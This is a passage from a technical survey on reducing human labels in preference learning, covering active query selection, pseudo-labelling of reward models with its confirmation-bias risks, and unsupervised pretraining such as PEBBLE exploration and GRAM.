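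Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, found this pattern with the earlier method on which Oh and colleagues based their rule. On Llama-2, the method did well in the first round but ended up worse than random selection. They give the same explanation, that once the scores are fairly accurate, the method mostly selects pairs whose answers the model can already predict. However, the method did well on Gemma-2B, so its success also depends on the model.

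Oh and colleagues also object to the extra computing time. A cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with their rule and 9 seconds with random selection. If each cycle covers a full batch of 64 pairs, the difference is less than three seconds per label. A person needs much longer than that to compare two chatbot responses, so the extra computing would be worthwhile if the rule saved even a modest share of the labels, but in these experiments it did not consistently save any.

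### Selecting pairs with a clear winner

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports a much more favourable result for selecting pairs with large gaps in quality. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each write a response. An epistemic neural network predicts the quality of each response and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and a rule picks two responses. A large language model then scores both, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response. The method retrains the network after each batch of labels.

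The researchers used each finished dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy's score is its average across tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general response quality, and the reward model's score comes from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

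| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model over small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the response that one randomly drawn reward function scores highest with the response that another scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the highest plausible quality of one response and the lowest plausible quality of the other. Both rules favour pairs that differ widely in quality while still exploring. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better policy than 60,000 labels on random pairs, which is six to twelve times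 as many. The researchers themselves claim equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data.

Infomax and double Thompson sampling, the two rules that used uncertainty estimates in the 2024 experiment, produced worse policies than random selection. DPO trains directly on the labeled pairs, so each pair is a training example as well as a source of information about preferences. Double Thompson sampling tends to compare two strong responses. Those comparisons help a reward model find the best of 100 responses, but DPO uses them to lower the relative probability of a response that was nearly as good as the winner. Pairing a strong response with a weak one gives DPO clearer examples of what to imitate and what to avoid.

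This distinction partly resolves a conflict with Zhao and Jun, who favour near-ties because they aim to predict the winner of every pair. But pairs with wide gaps also produced the best reward model in this experiment, so near-ties aren't necessarily best for training reward models either.

The method in the last row of the table weakens the case that choosing queries saves labels. It always pairs a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It uses no labels, yet under DPO it beat every rule that uses them. Much of the benefit of the other two gap-seeking rules may therefore come from pairing strong models with weak ones, which a developer can do without collecting any labels.

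However, the label-free pairs were poor for training a reward model, and they lost much of their advantage under two alternatives to DPO. The gap-seeking rules did well in all these settings. For reward models, selection saved only about a third of the labels, since it took 40,000 to match the full unselected dataset of about 60,000. Random pairs also worked well for reward models, and the researchers suggest that variety matters more in this case than a large difference in quality.

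More than half of double reverse Thompson sampling's lead over random selection comes from AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality judged by a language model. The method also beat random selection on mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness, but by less. The saving doesn't account for the computation needed to generate 30 responses to every prompt, which the researchers call substantial.

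### Selecting by gradients or by prompt

Lin and colleagues bring D-optimal design to language models. The linear version measures how different a pair's features are from those of earlier pairs. ActiveDPO replaces the features with gradients, which describe how a small change in each of the policy's weights would affect a response's score. If g is the difference between the gradients of the two responses, the rule picks the pair with the largest

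uncertainty = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where V adds up the products g gᵀ for the pairs already selected. A pair scores highly if its label could change the policy in ways that earlier labels could not.

A language model has far too many weights for V to be stored directly, so the program calculates gradients only for a small set of added weights and randomly compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It also rescales all gradients to the same magnitude, because otherwise a response's length would affect its chance of being selected.

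Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on summaries and long answers to questions, using three policies with two to seven billion parameters. In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labeling. For a given number of labels, it generally produced policies with higher average rewards than random selection and two other rules did. Random selection is the most useful comparison because one of the other methods did not generate new responses as the policy improved.

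These experiments used far fewer labels than those of Asghari and colleagues, and a reward model both provided the labels and evaluated the policies, on only 100 prompts per task. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. On one task with Llama-2, ActiveDPO had no clear lead by the last round. If the differences keep shrinking as models grow, gains on a two-billion-parameter model may be weak evidence of gains on the largest models.

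Selecting prompts instead of pairs can avoid wasting labels on questions whose answers are all alike. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, have a language model write five responses to each prompt and use an existing reward model to predict the winner of every pair. They then calculate

preference variance = mean of (P − 1/2)²

where P is the predicted chance that one response beats another. If every pair is evenly matched, the variance is zero. If every pair has a 90% favourite, it is 0.16, and it can't exceed 0.25. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" gets a low value because the responses are nearly equivalent. A request for help with hacking gets a high one, since some responses comply and others refuse.

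Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. A prompt with very low variance therefore cannot change the policy much, though high variance doesn't guarantee a useful update. Unlike ensemble disagreement, preference variance doesn't measure the reward model's uncertainty. It favours prompts whose responses receive clearly different scores from the reward model.

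In four comparisons, policies trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat those trained on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for response length. The headline result comes from a second experiment, in which a policy trained on the top 10% of prompts won 37.0% of its comparisons, compared with 36.4% for one trained on all of them. That experiment didn't test a policy trained on a random 10%. The policy trained on all the data barely improved after the first 64%, so a much smaller random sample might have done nearly as well.

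The dataset in this experiment, UltraFeedback, is synthetic data scored by a language model, according to *ActiveUltraFeedback*, although Guo and colleagues describe its labels as human. Their method also needs a trained reward model before the first query. In a new field without one, a developer would have to collect labels to train it or hope that a general-purpose reward model works there. A small reward model may be enough, since one with a billion parameters selected prompts about as well as one with eight billion.

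### Why the results disagree

The studies measure different things, and their headline figures are not comparable:

| Study | Candidates | What the rule selects | Source of labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 responses from a fixed model | Pairs | Simulated rater | Random pairs from the same model |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 responses from the current policy | Pairs | Simulated rater | Offline RLHF for the tenfold figure |
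| Oh and colleagues | Current policy's responses | Prompts, then pairs | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Random pairs in online DPO |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | 30 responses from 30 models | Pairs | Language model | Random pairs from the same 30 models |
| Lin and colleagues | 3,000 pairs from the current policy | Prompts and pairs together | Reward model | Random pairs from the current policy |
| Guo and colleagues | Five responses per prompt | Prompts | Language model, in the 10% experiment | The full dataset |

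Much of the apparent conflict between the two most opposed results comes from their different baselines. Oh and colleagues' baseline selected queries at random but used fresh responses. Asghari and colleagues got their tenfold figure by comparing exploration with a program that had neither fresh responses nor chosen queries. The two studies disagree directly only about whether selecting queries adds anything to online learning.

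On that narrower question, Asghari and colleagues had the advantage in both training method and selection rule. They used labels to train a reward model, which generalises to many other pairs, whereas each label in online DPO trains the policy on one pair. Their rule selects pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, while the rule that Oh and colleagues tested selects pairs on which a single policy is confident. The failure of the confidence-based rule is good evidence against using it in online DPO but weak evidence against choosing queries in general.

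The pool of candidate responses can also determine whether a rule helps or hurts. Oh and colleagues and *ActiveUltraFeedback* both tested rules that seek large gaps in predicted quality. A small policy's responses to the same prompt may all be of similar quality, so a large predicted gap can be an error or reflect a difference in style. Large gaps in quality are common and easier to identify among responses from 30 models of very different sizes. The gap-seeking rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also used a reward model trained on the labels, with uncertainty estimates, instead of scores derived from the policy.

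In most of the studies, the same model supplied the labels and judged the policies, so a method can score higher by learning that model's mistakes. *ActiveUltraFeedback* partly avoids this by also testing policies on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, where its best selection rules still beat random selection. None of the six studies had people answer the queries it chose.

If a developer already trains a reward model on the current policy's responses, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement is the best-supported option, though its advantage over random pairs is probably well below tenfold. For DPO with responses from many models, pairing strong responses with weak ones has better support, but label-free pairs are worth testing first. For online DPO with a small policy, random selection is a reasonable default because the evidence for a better rule comes mainly from ActiveDPO's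 small experiments.

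## Can a reward model label its own training data?

However well a program chooses its queries, most pairs stay unlabelled. Pseudo-labelling makes use of these pairs by treating a reward model's own predictions as labels. It usually has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the human labels.
2. Use it to predict the winner of each unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs with confident predictions and discard the rest.
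4. Train on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together, then return to step 2 with the new model.

Confidence here means the predicted probability of the more likely winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 80% confidence requires a gap of 1.4 points between the two scores, and 99% requires 4.6.

### SURF and temporal cropping

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added pseudo-labelling to PEBBLE for simulated robots. Their reward model minimises

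loss = mean of L(labelled pair, label) + λ × mean of [ L(unlabelled pair, pseudo-label) × keep ]

where L is the cross-entropy loss, and "keep" is 1 if the confidence exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The weight λ, which sets how much the pseudo-labels count, was 1 in the main experiments. The threshold was 0.999 on three tasks and 0.99 on the others.

SURF also uses temporal cropping to get more training examples from each label. It takes a stretch of 45 to 55 steps from each 60-step clip in a pair and keeps the original label. The two stretches can start at different points, but they have the same length because the reward model adds up the rewards at every step. A rater who preferred one clip would probably still prefer it with a few steps missing, unless those steps showed the robot completing the task.

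An error-free simulated rater answered the queries. On Window Open, a robot arm task, SURF matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward with 400 queries. PEBBLE did far worse with 400 and had needed 2,500 in its original paper. SURF therefore used about a sixth as many queries, though this is approximate because the two results come from different papers. SURF matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in four of the six robot arm tasks.

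On the Walker robot with 100 queries, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and using both worked best. The gains were larger with 50 or 100 queries than with 200 or 400. Thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 gave similar results, but 0.95 performed worse.

Such high thresholds suit a rater that never makes mistakes. If confidence were capped at 95%, as Christiano and colleagues did, a threshold of 0.99 would reject every pair.

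### Why a confident prediction can add information

A pseudo-label seems redundant. If a reward model is 99% confident that A beats B, a pseudo-label for A changes the score gap only about a hundredth as much as a human label for B would. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, note that training on pseudo-labels without a confidence filter would just reproduce the initial model.

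The extra information must come from structure in the unlabelled data. SURF predicts a pseudo-label from two full clips but trains on cropped versions, for which the model's predictions may be less confident. Training therefore pushes the model to make the same prediction for similar behaviour, and a confident prediction can spread to clips unlike any that people labelled.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that self-training can correct mistakes in classification, such as sorting pictures by what they show. They call two examples neighbours if small changes, such as cropping, could make them nearly identical. Their first main assumption, separation, is that examples from different classes are rarely neighbours. The second, expansion, is that any small set of examples from a class has a neighbourhood at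 least c times as large as the set, where c is greater than 1.

Suppose that c is 5 and that 4% of a class has wrong pseudo-labels. The neighbourhood of these mistakes then covers at least 20% of the class, so correctly labelled examples in that neighbourhood make up at least 16% of the class. A model that must label neighbours alike will tend to correct the mistakes. This works only if the initial labels are good enough. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a result in which unlabelled data can bring a classifier arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy if the initial error rate is below a fixed constant.

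Preferences fit these assumptions only partly. Pairs of responses range from clear wins to near-ties, and two almost identical pairs on either side of a tie have opposite labels, which violates separation. A confidence threshold helps because it removes many of the pairs near the boundary. But the remaining pairs are mostly easy, so pseudo-labels give little direct help with close decisions.

### Self-training for language models

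He and colleagues applied the four steps to language models with a threshold of 0.8. They took about 700,000 labelled pairs from eight public datasets, hid most of the labels, and ran three rounds of pseudo-labelling. Each round restarted from the original language model to avoid overfitting. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench for Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters:

| Original labels | Pseudo-labels in the last round | Accuracy |
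|---|---|---|
| 43,750 | 0 | 68.8% |
| 43,750 | about 308,000 | 84.2% |
| 175,000 | 0 | 83.7% |
| 700,000 | 0 | 86.2% |

Pseudo-labelling helped about as much as quadrupling the number of original labels. The researchers didn't expect it to add much to the model trained on 175,000 labels, which already performed nearly as well as it did with the full dataset. Starting from 175,000 labels, pseudo-labelling raised a weaker model, Gemma-2B, from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% when it was trained on all the labels.

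The better reward model also produced a better policy. He and colleagues used the Gemma reward models to label data for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the policy scored 2.29 out of 10 when the reward model had been self-trained and 1.76 when it had not. Both scores are very low, so this is weak evidence about capable policies.

### Learning from single responses

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives pseudo-labels to single responses instead of pairs, so it can use ordinary training data in which each prompt has one answer. The method trains the policy without a separate reward model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment) under the policy.

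The program estimates how these scores are distributed among the preferred and rejected responses in the labelled pairs. It then finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest of them. It compares each unpaired response with an imaginary one that scores exactly at the threshold, and labels the unpaired response the winner if it scores higher and the loser if it scores lower. At first, training uses only the labelled pairs. Their weight then falls exponentially towards their share of the data.

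The main experiment used 611 labelled pairs, or 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset, and 20,786 unpaired responses. A policy based on Mistral-7B won 26.7% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for response length. The best of six other methods won 19.1% with ten times as many labels.

That gain didn't carry over to every test or model. The same Mistral policy scored 7.7 on MT-Bench, while the baseline with ten times as many labels scored 7.8. On Llama3-8B with 1% of the labels, the new method had a win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.9% for the method of He and colleagues. The UltraFeedback labels were also synthetic. Some of the gain may come from imitating good unpaired answers rather than from better knowledge of preferences. In one example, the policy's instructions for sewing on a button adopted the format of an unpaired response on the same subject.

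A single threshold for all prompts can also fail because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Suppose a reward model assigns scores of 101 and 100 to two responses to one prompt, and scores of 1 and 0 to two responses to another. It may rank both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt as winners and both responses to the second as losers.

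Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, correct for this by adding a penalty to the reward model's loss:

penalty = mean of [ (score of preferred response + score of rejected response) / 2 ]²

The penalty pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero, so the scores in the example would become 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts. The researchers trained reward models for individual users, with 50 to 150 labelled pairs per user in the main group. Pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for these users by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. The penalty made almost no difference when the model trained only on human labels, so ordinary accuracy on pairs would not have revealed the problem.

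Pseudo-labels also helped more when the unlabelled responses came from the same language models as the labelled ones. In a test with simulated users and deliberately noisy labels, the gain was 3.2 points in that case and 0.7 points when all the unlabelled responses came from other models.

### A small model that labels for a larger one

The pseudo-labels can come from a different model than the one that learns from them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small reward model on 30% of the human labels, used it to label the other 70% of the pairs, and then trained a larger policy on those pseudo-labels. The reward model had 125 million or 500 million parameters. It had learned from human choices, unlike a language model prompted to judge without any labels for the task.

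The method keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by

weight = 2P − 1

where P is the annotator's confidence. A pair at 50% has no influence, and a pair at 90% has a weight of 0.8. If the confidence is accurate, the annotator's error rate e on a pair is 1 − P, so the weight equals 1 − 2e, the factor by which random errors shrink the average label. Weighting by this factor is a sound way to combine labels of differing reliability.

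The researchers compared these policies with ones trained by ordinary DPO on all the human labels. They measured each policy's win rate, meaning how often another reward model preferred its response to one from its starting model. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy's win rate averaged 70.6% over four datasets with 30% of the human labels and 65.1% with all of them. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, the averages were 68.8% and 66.4%, although it did better with all the labels on Anthropic's full dataset. With 20% of the labels, a policy trained on pseudo-labels had a win rate of 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for one trained on all the human labels.

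Noise in the human labels could partly explain how these pseudo-labels could beat human ones even though the annotators agreed with people on only 63% to 69% of pairs. If Anthropic's crowdworkers are right about 75% of the time and the annotator's mistakes are independent of theirs, an annotator that agrees with them 64% of the time is right about 78% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the annotator also learns the mistakes that raters share.

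The evidence that pseudo-labels are better than human labels is weak. Each result comes from a single run and was scored only by a reward model. The policies also started from different models, because each was first trained to imitate the responses that its own labels marked as preferred. If the researchers compared each policy with its own starting model, as their description suggests, the policies trained on human labels may have had stronger baselines.

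The evidence for weighting over a fixed threshold is stronger because both versions used the same annotator. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the Qwen policy had a win rate of 70.8% with weighting and 58.7% with only the 30% of pairs that had the most confident labels. The best cutoff also varied between datasets, and a developer with few labels would struggle to find it.

### How errors reinforce themselves

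A confidence threshold doesn't filter out mistakes that the model is confident about. Once such a mistake enters the training set, the next model is more likely to repeat it with greater confidence. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They reduced it in image classification by including a minimum number of human labels in every training batch and by training on blends of images.

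Confirmation bias is most likely when the first model has learned from very few labels. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested SURF with ten labels per task and fixed recordings of robot behaviour. On four robot arm tasks, SURF raised the average success rate from 31% to 51%. On a dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, it lowered the score from 36.5 to 9.3, while training on the true reward gave 87.5. The researchers attribute the drop to confirmation bias. People labelled the Hopper dataset, whereas a simulated rater labelled most of the other tasks.

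For language models, response length is an obvious source of repeated errors. *RRM* (2024) found that the longer response was the preferred one in about 60% of the training pairs it examined. Reward models also tend to rely more on length when labels are poor. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.39 after half the training labels were swapped at random.

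How much harm wrong pseudo-labels do depends on which pairs they affect. Suppose a reward model trained on 1,000 correct human labels adds 10,000 pseudo-labels that are 95% right. If the 500 errors are random, each pseudo-label is worth (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 81%, of a correct label. The 10,000 pseudo-labels are then worth up to 8,100 human labels, for a total of 9,100. On the summarisation curve, that would add about 3.5 points of accuracy. This is an upper limit, because confident pairs tend to be easy and all the pseudo-labels derive from the same 1,000 human answers.

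Now suppose that all 500 errors favour the longer response, and that the longer response is truly better in 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs. The pseudo-labels then favour it in 6,500. They are still 95% correct overall, but only 87.5% correct on the 4,000 pairs where the shorter response is better. With random errors, they would have favoured the longer response in 5,900 pairs, slightly fewer than the true 6,000.

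The damage is greater if the errors are concentrated in one kind of pair. Suppose they all occur among 800 pseudo-labeled pairs of a short, correct answer and a long, flawed one. If such pairs are equally common in the human data, it contains 80 of them, too few to have taught the model this exception to its preference for length. The combined training set then has 380 correct labels for these pairs (80 human labels and 300 pseudo-labels) and 500 wrong ones. If every label counts equally, the next model learns to prefer the long, flawed answer and may get all 800 pairs wrong.

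The pseudo-labels' overall accuracy would fall only from 95% to 92%, which is easy to miss unless the developer tests these pairs separately. To outnumber 800 wrong pseudo-labels, people would have to label more than 10,000 pairs from the usual mixture, over ten times as many as they labelled at the start. The expansion argument doesn't help either, because most neighbours of a wrongly labelled pair are also wrongly labelled.

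Giving human labels more weight can stop the cycle. SURF's loss averages human labels and pseudo-labels separately, so with λ at 1 each human label in the example would count as much as ten pseudo-labels. The correct answers would then outweigh the wrong ones by 1,100 to 500. He and colleagues instead pooled the two sets, and pseudo-labels made up 88% of the data in Llama's last round. Lee and colleagues' schedule reduces the weight of human comparisons to about 3% in the experiment with 611 pairs, so it helps early in training but protects less against errors that build up later.

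Results from He et al. may show such errors. They ran pseudo-labelling on PairRM, a small reward model, without adding any original labels. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but fell from 53.3% to 43.0% on the difficult chat questions. They attribute the fall to length, since those questions favour simpler answers. Llama3-8B, which had more capacity and started with human labels, improved on the same questions.

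Developers can also correct a known bias directly. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a policy that labels its own responses for further rounds of DPO. Its labels favoured long responses, and each round would reinforce this bias, so the method adjusts the scores for length before choosing the preferred responses. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses a more general filter, which withholds a label when a reward model's current judgement conflicts with its earlier ones. This filter removes errors that vary between rounds, but it would not remove a consistent preference for longer responses.

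A similarity measure that does not depend on the reward model offers a better check. Luu and colleagues use a video model already trained on recordings of human activities. It represents each clip as a list of numbers, and the program matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones so that the total distance between matched clips is as small as possible. If clip A mostly matches clips that raters preferred, and clip B matches clips they rejected, the pseudo-label marks A as preferred. Because the reward model does not choose these pseudo-labels, its early mistakes cannot spread through them.

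With the same ten labels per task, this method scored 91.1 on the Hopper dataset, compared with 9.3 for SURF, and averaged a 68% success rate on the robot arm tasks. On a physical robot arm, it succeeded in eight of ten trials at lifting a banana, using five human labels, and in seven of ten at opening a drawer, using ten labels. Training on the human labels alone produced five successes on each task. However, the video model can introduce its own biases, which more rounds of pseudo-labelling would not remove.

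## What can training without labels contribute before the first question?

Pseudo-labelling needs some human labels to start from, but useful training can begin before anyone has answered a query. A robot can practise moving, and a reward model can start from a language model instead of random weights. Both kinds of pretraining are meant to make the first labels more informative, though neither reveals what people want.

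### Exploring before the first query

An untrained policy moves at random. A rater who compares two clips of a robot twitching on the floor has little reason to prefer either, and the answer reveals little about how the robot should walk. PEBBLE, the robot training method whose query selection was described earlier, therefore lets the policy explore before the first query.

During this phase, the policy earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A state is the list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The program stores every state the policy reaches and calculates

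novelty reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest stored state)

A state earns a reward of 0 if its k-th nearest neighbour is one unit away, and −2.3 if that neighbour is a tenth of a unit away. As the policy visits more of a region, the distances between states there shrink, so it has to go elsewhere to keep its reward from falling.

The formula is a way to maximise entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its time evenly over many states. Entropy is the average of −log(density), where density measures how crowded the stored states are around a point. If the k-th nearest of N stored states is at distance d, then a ball of radius d contains about k of them. With q numbers in each state, the ball's volume is proportional to d^q, so

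density ≈ constant × k / (N d^q)

−log(density) ≈ q log d + constant

Raising the average log distance therefore raises the entropy, and the program never has to model the density itself.

Exploration lasts 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes on the walking tasks. Queries then begin, and the policy learns from the reward model instead.

PEBBLE keeps learning from stored behaviour, whose scores soon go out of date. Suppose the first labels favour any forward movement, so the reward model scores a forward lunge +1. Later labels show that raters dislike lunges that end in a fall, and the score drops to −1. Without rescoring, the store would contain nearly identical lunges with opposite scores. PEBBLE therefore rescores every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This also makes behaviour from the exploration phase usable as ordinary training data, because the reward model's scores replace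 the novelty rewards.

### How much exploration contributes

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method, using a simulated rater and three walking or running robots. PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 labels, and the older method received 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE did as well as its learning algorithm did with the true reward. The older method did worse than its own learning algorithm did with the true reward, even with 2,100 labels.

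This comparison combines exploration, rescoring and a different learning algorithm. On the four-legged Quadruped, the researchers kept the new algorithm and added the other two parts one at a time, using 1,400 labels. Rescoring gave a large improvement, and adding exploration then made learning faster and the final policy better. Exploration also improved the older method on Quadruped and Walker, so it can help without rescoring. The algorithm's contribution is harder to isolate because two algorithms may perform differently even when both learn from the true reward.

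The researchers also answered queries themselves. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries, a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50, and Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. Each behaviour took them at most an hour. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 queries for a backflip, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole reduction to exploration. In another test, a policy trained on a flawed reward formula got the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human queries, the researchers trained a policy that used both legs.

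### When exploration misses the behaviour that matters

PEBBLE needed far more labels for robot arms, with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 simulated queries per task. One likely reason is that unfamiliar states are often useless. Suppose the state consists of the positions of the robot's hand and a block. The hand can easily move to a spot 30 centimetres from anywhere it has been, while nudging the block two centimetres changes the state by only two centimetres. At first, waving the hand in empty air therefore earns more reward than touching the block. Touching the block becomes more novel only after the hand has covered most of the space it can reach, which may take much longer than 10,000 steps. A designer could give the block's position more weight when measuring the distance between states, but that requires knowing in advance that the block matters.

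Tasks with several stages are harder still. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, point out that a rater can't give feedback on where an arm should move a block until the arm has learned to grasp it. Suppose a task has three stages, and an exploring policy has a 5% chance of completing each stage it reaches. In ten episodes, it has a 40% chance of completing the first stage at least once. But it completes all three in only one episode in 8,000, so the first queries will almost never show the finished task.

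Labels about the first stage can gradually fix this. If they raise its success rate to 90%, the policy will complete the second stage in 4.5% of episodes instead of 0.25%, giving raters something to compare. Exploration can make the first round of labels more useful, but a task like this still needs later rounds.

### Starting a reward model from a language model

A reward model for text that started from random weights would face a similar problem, since it would have to learn grammar and meaning from the labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started their reward model from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They wanted a policy that continues passages from books in a positive tone or with vivid descriptions.

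For each query, a rater picked the best of four continuations. Each choice settles three pairwise comparisons and can carry up to two bits. With 5,000 of these labels, the policy trained for tone won 88% of comparisons with the original model, which is the figure Gleave and Irving cite, and the policy trained for description won 86%. More labels barely helped, since policies trained with 20,000 won only 52% and 53% of comparisons with those trained with 5,000.

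The researchers suggest that training for style needs few labels because language models can learn to recognise positive text from very few examples. Their experiments don't measure how many labels pretraining saved, because none of them included a reward model trained from scratch.

### Pretraining on other people's preferences

Reward models can also learn from preferences that people have already expressed for other reasons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained pretrained language models on millions of pairs of texts from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on small labelled datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics. In a Wikipedia pair, the worse text could be an edit that someone had reverted as suspected vandalism.

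With 500 labelled pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but it did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less.

The researchers found that it was better not to teach the model a ranking. Instead of training it to score text A above text B, they attached a tag to each text and trained the model to prefer the correct tag:

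- "Good" with A beats "bad" with A.
- "Bad" with B beats "good" with B.

Tags let the model learn what separates good text from bad without placing all texts in a single order. Compared with ordinary rankings, they improved later accuracy by an average of 5% with 500 labelled pairs and 2% with 5,000. The researchers think this is because a new task may require a quite different ranking, so a model that has learned one ranking must first unlearn it. An experiment with artificial data appeared to support this explanation.

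Wang and colleagues, whose 15 million forum votes appeared earlier, tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They used ordinary rankings and then trained the model on three labelled datasets. The table shows the accuracy of their 72-billion-parameter model on two tests with checkable answers:

| Labels | Maths, no votes | Maths, with votes | Code, no votes | Code, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
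| 7,000 | 69.9% | 77.2% | 60.8% | 69.3% |
| 100,000 | 72.8% | 78.2% | 67.3% | 70.2% |
| 800,000 | 79.4% | 83.0% | 72.2% | 73.5% |

Using 7,000 labels with the votes gave better results than using 100,000 labels without them, although the datasets also differ in quality. The gains shrank as the number of labels grew. With 800,000 labels, the votes lowered accuracy on another maths test by 1.6 points.

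For predicting chatbot users' choices, the gain was only 1.9 points with 7,000 labels and 0.8 points with 800,000. This limits how far the method can reduce the need for human labels, because a program can often check maths and code without a reward model. Wang and colleagues argue that reward models matter most for questions of taste, and that progress there depends more on better labelling than on more pretraining data.

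They also trained two policies, one using a reward model that had been trained on the votes and one using a reward model that had not. The policy with the votes scored 1.1 to 7.9 points higher on five of the company's own tests. It gained two points on one public test and almost nothing on two others.

### Pretraining on responses without any preferences

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) pretrained a reward model on pairs of responses without preference labels. The model learned to write both responses to a prompt, one after the other. It then learned from labels to name the better one. The first stage is meant to teach the model how responses to the same prompt can differ.

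The researchers used 400,000 pairs for both stages and hid the labels during the first. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 85.1%, compared with 80.7% for a model trained the same way without the first stage. Both models learned from the same labels, so the 4.4-point gain is good evidence that the unlabelled stage helps.

Adapted to summaries with 3,000 labels, GRAM was 75.6% accurate, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on 92,000. On the summarisation curve from the OpenAI project, a gap of 2.2 points corresponds to two doublings of the number of labels, so the second model would have needed about 23,000 to match GRAM. Someone who already has GRAM therefore needs roughly an eighth as many summary labels. That comparison leaves out the 400,000 general labels used to train GRAM before it was given any summaries.

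A further experiment varied the unlabelled data. Each model trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs, or none, and then on 5,000 summary labels:

| Unlabelled data | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Pretraining on relevant data helped most, with accuracy more than seven points higher than after pretraining on general data without summaries. The gain over no pretraining is less convincing, because the baseline without pretraining reached only 56.5%. Based on the summarisation curve, a model trained on 5,000 labels should reach about 73%, only about five points below one trained on 92,000. The baseline is so much lower that its training probably went wrong.

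### Adapting to a new task

Meta-learning trains a model specifically to learn quickly from a few examples. It needs labels for earlier tasks, but it can reduce the number for the next one. Hejna and Sadigh used it to pretrain a reward model for robot arms. If w is the model's starting weights, α is the size of a training step and L is the loss on one task's labels, the method chooses w to minimise

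Σ over earlier tasks of L(w − α∇L(w))

The term in brackets is the set of weights after one training step on that task. The starting weights can therefore perform poorly on every task, as long as a small correction makes them perform well. A reward model pretrained on opening windows and drawers might need only a few labels to learn about opening doors.

After pretraining on ten tasks, the method trained on six new ones with a twentieth of the largest label budget PEBBLE had used on each. It reached success rates near 100% on almost all of them, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. After every round of queries, the method resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and adapts it again to all the labels so far. When the researchers skipped this reset and continued training instead, the pretrained model still generally beat PEBBLE but did worse than the full method.

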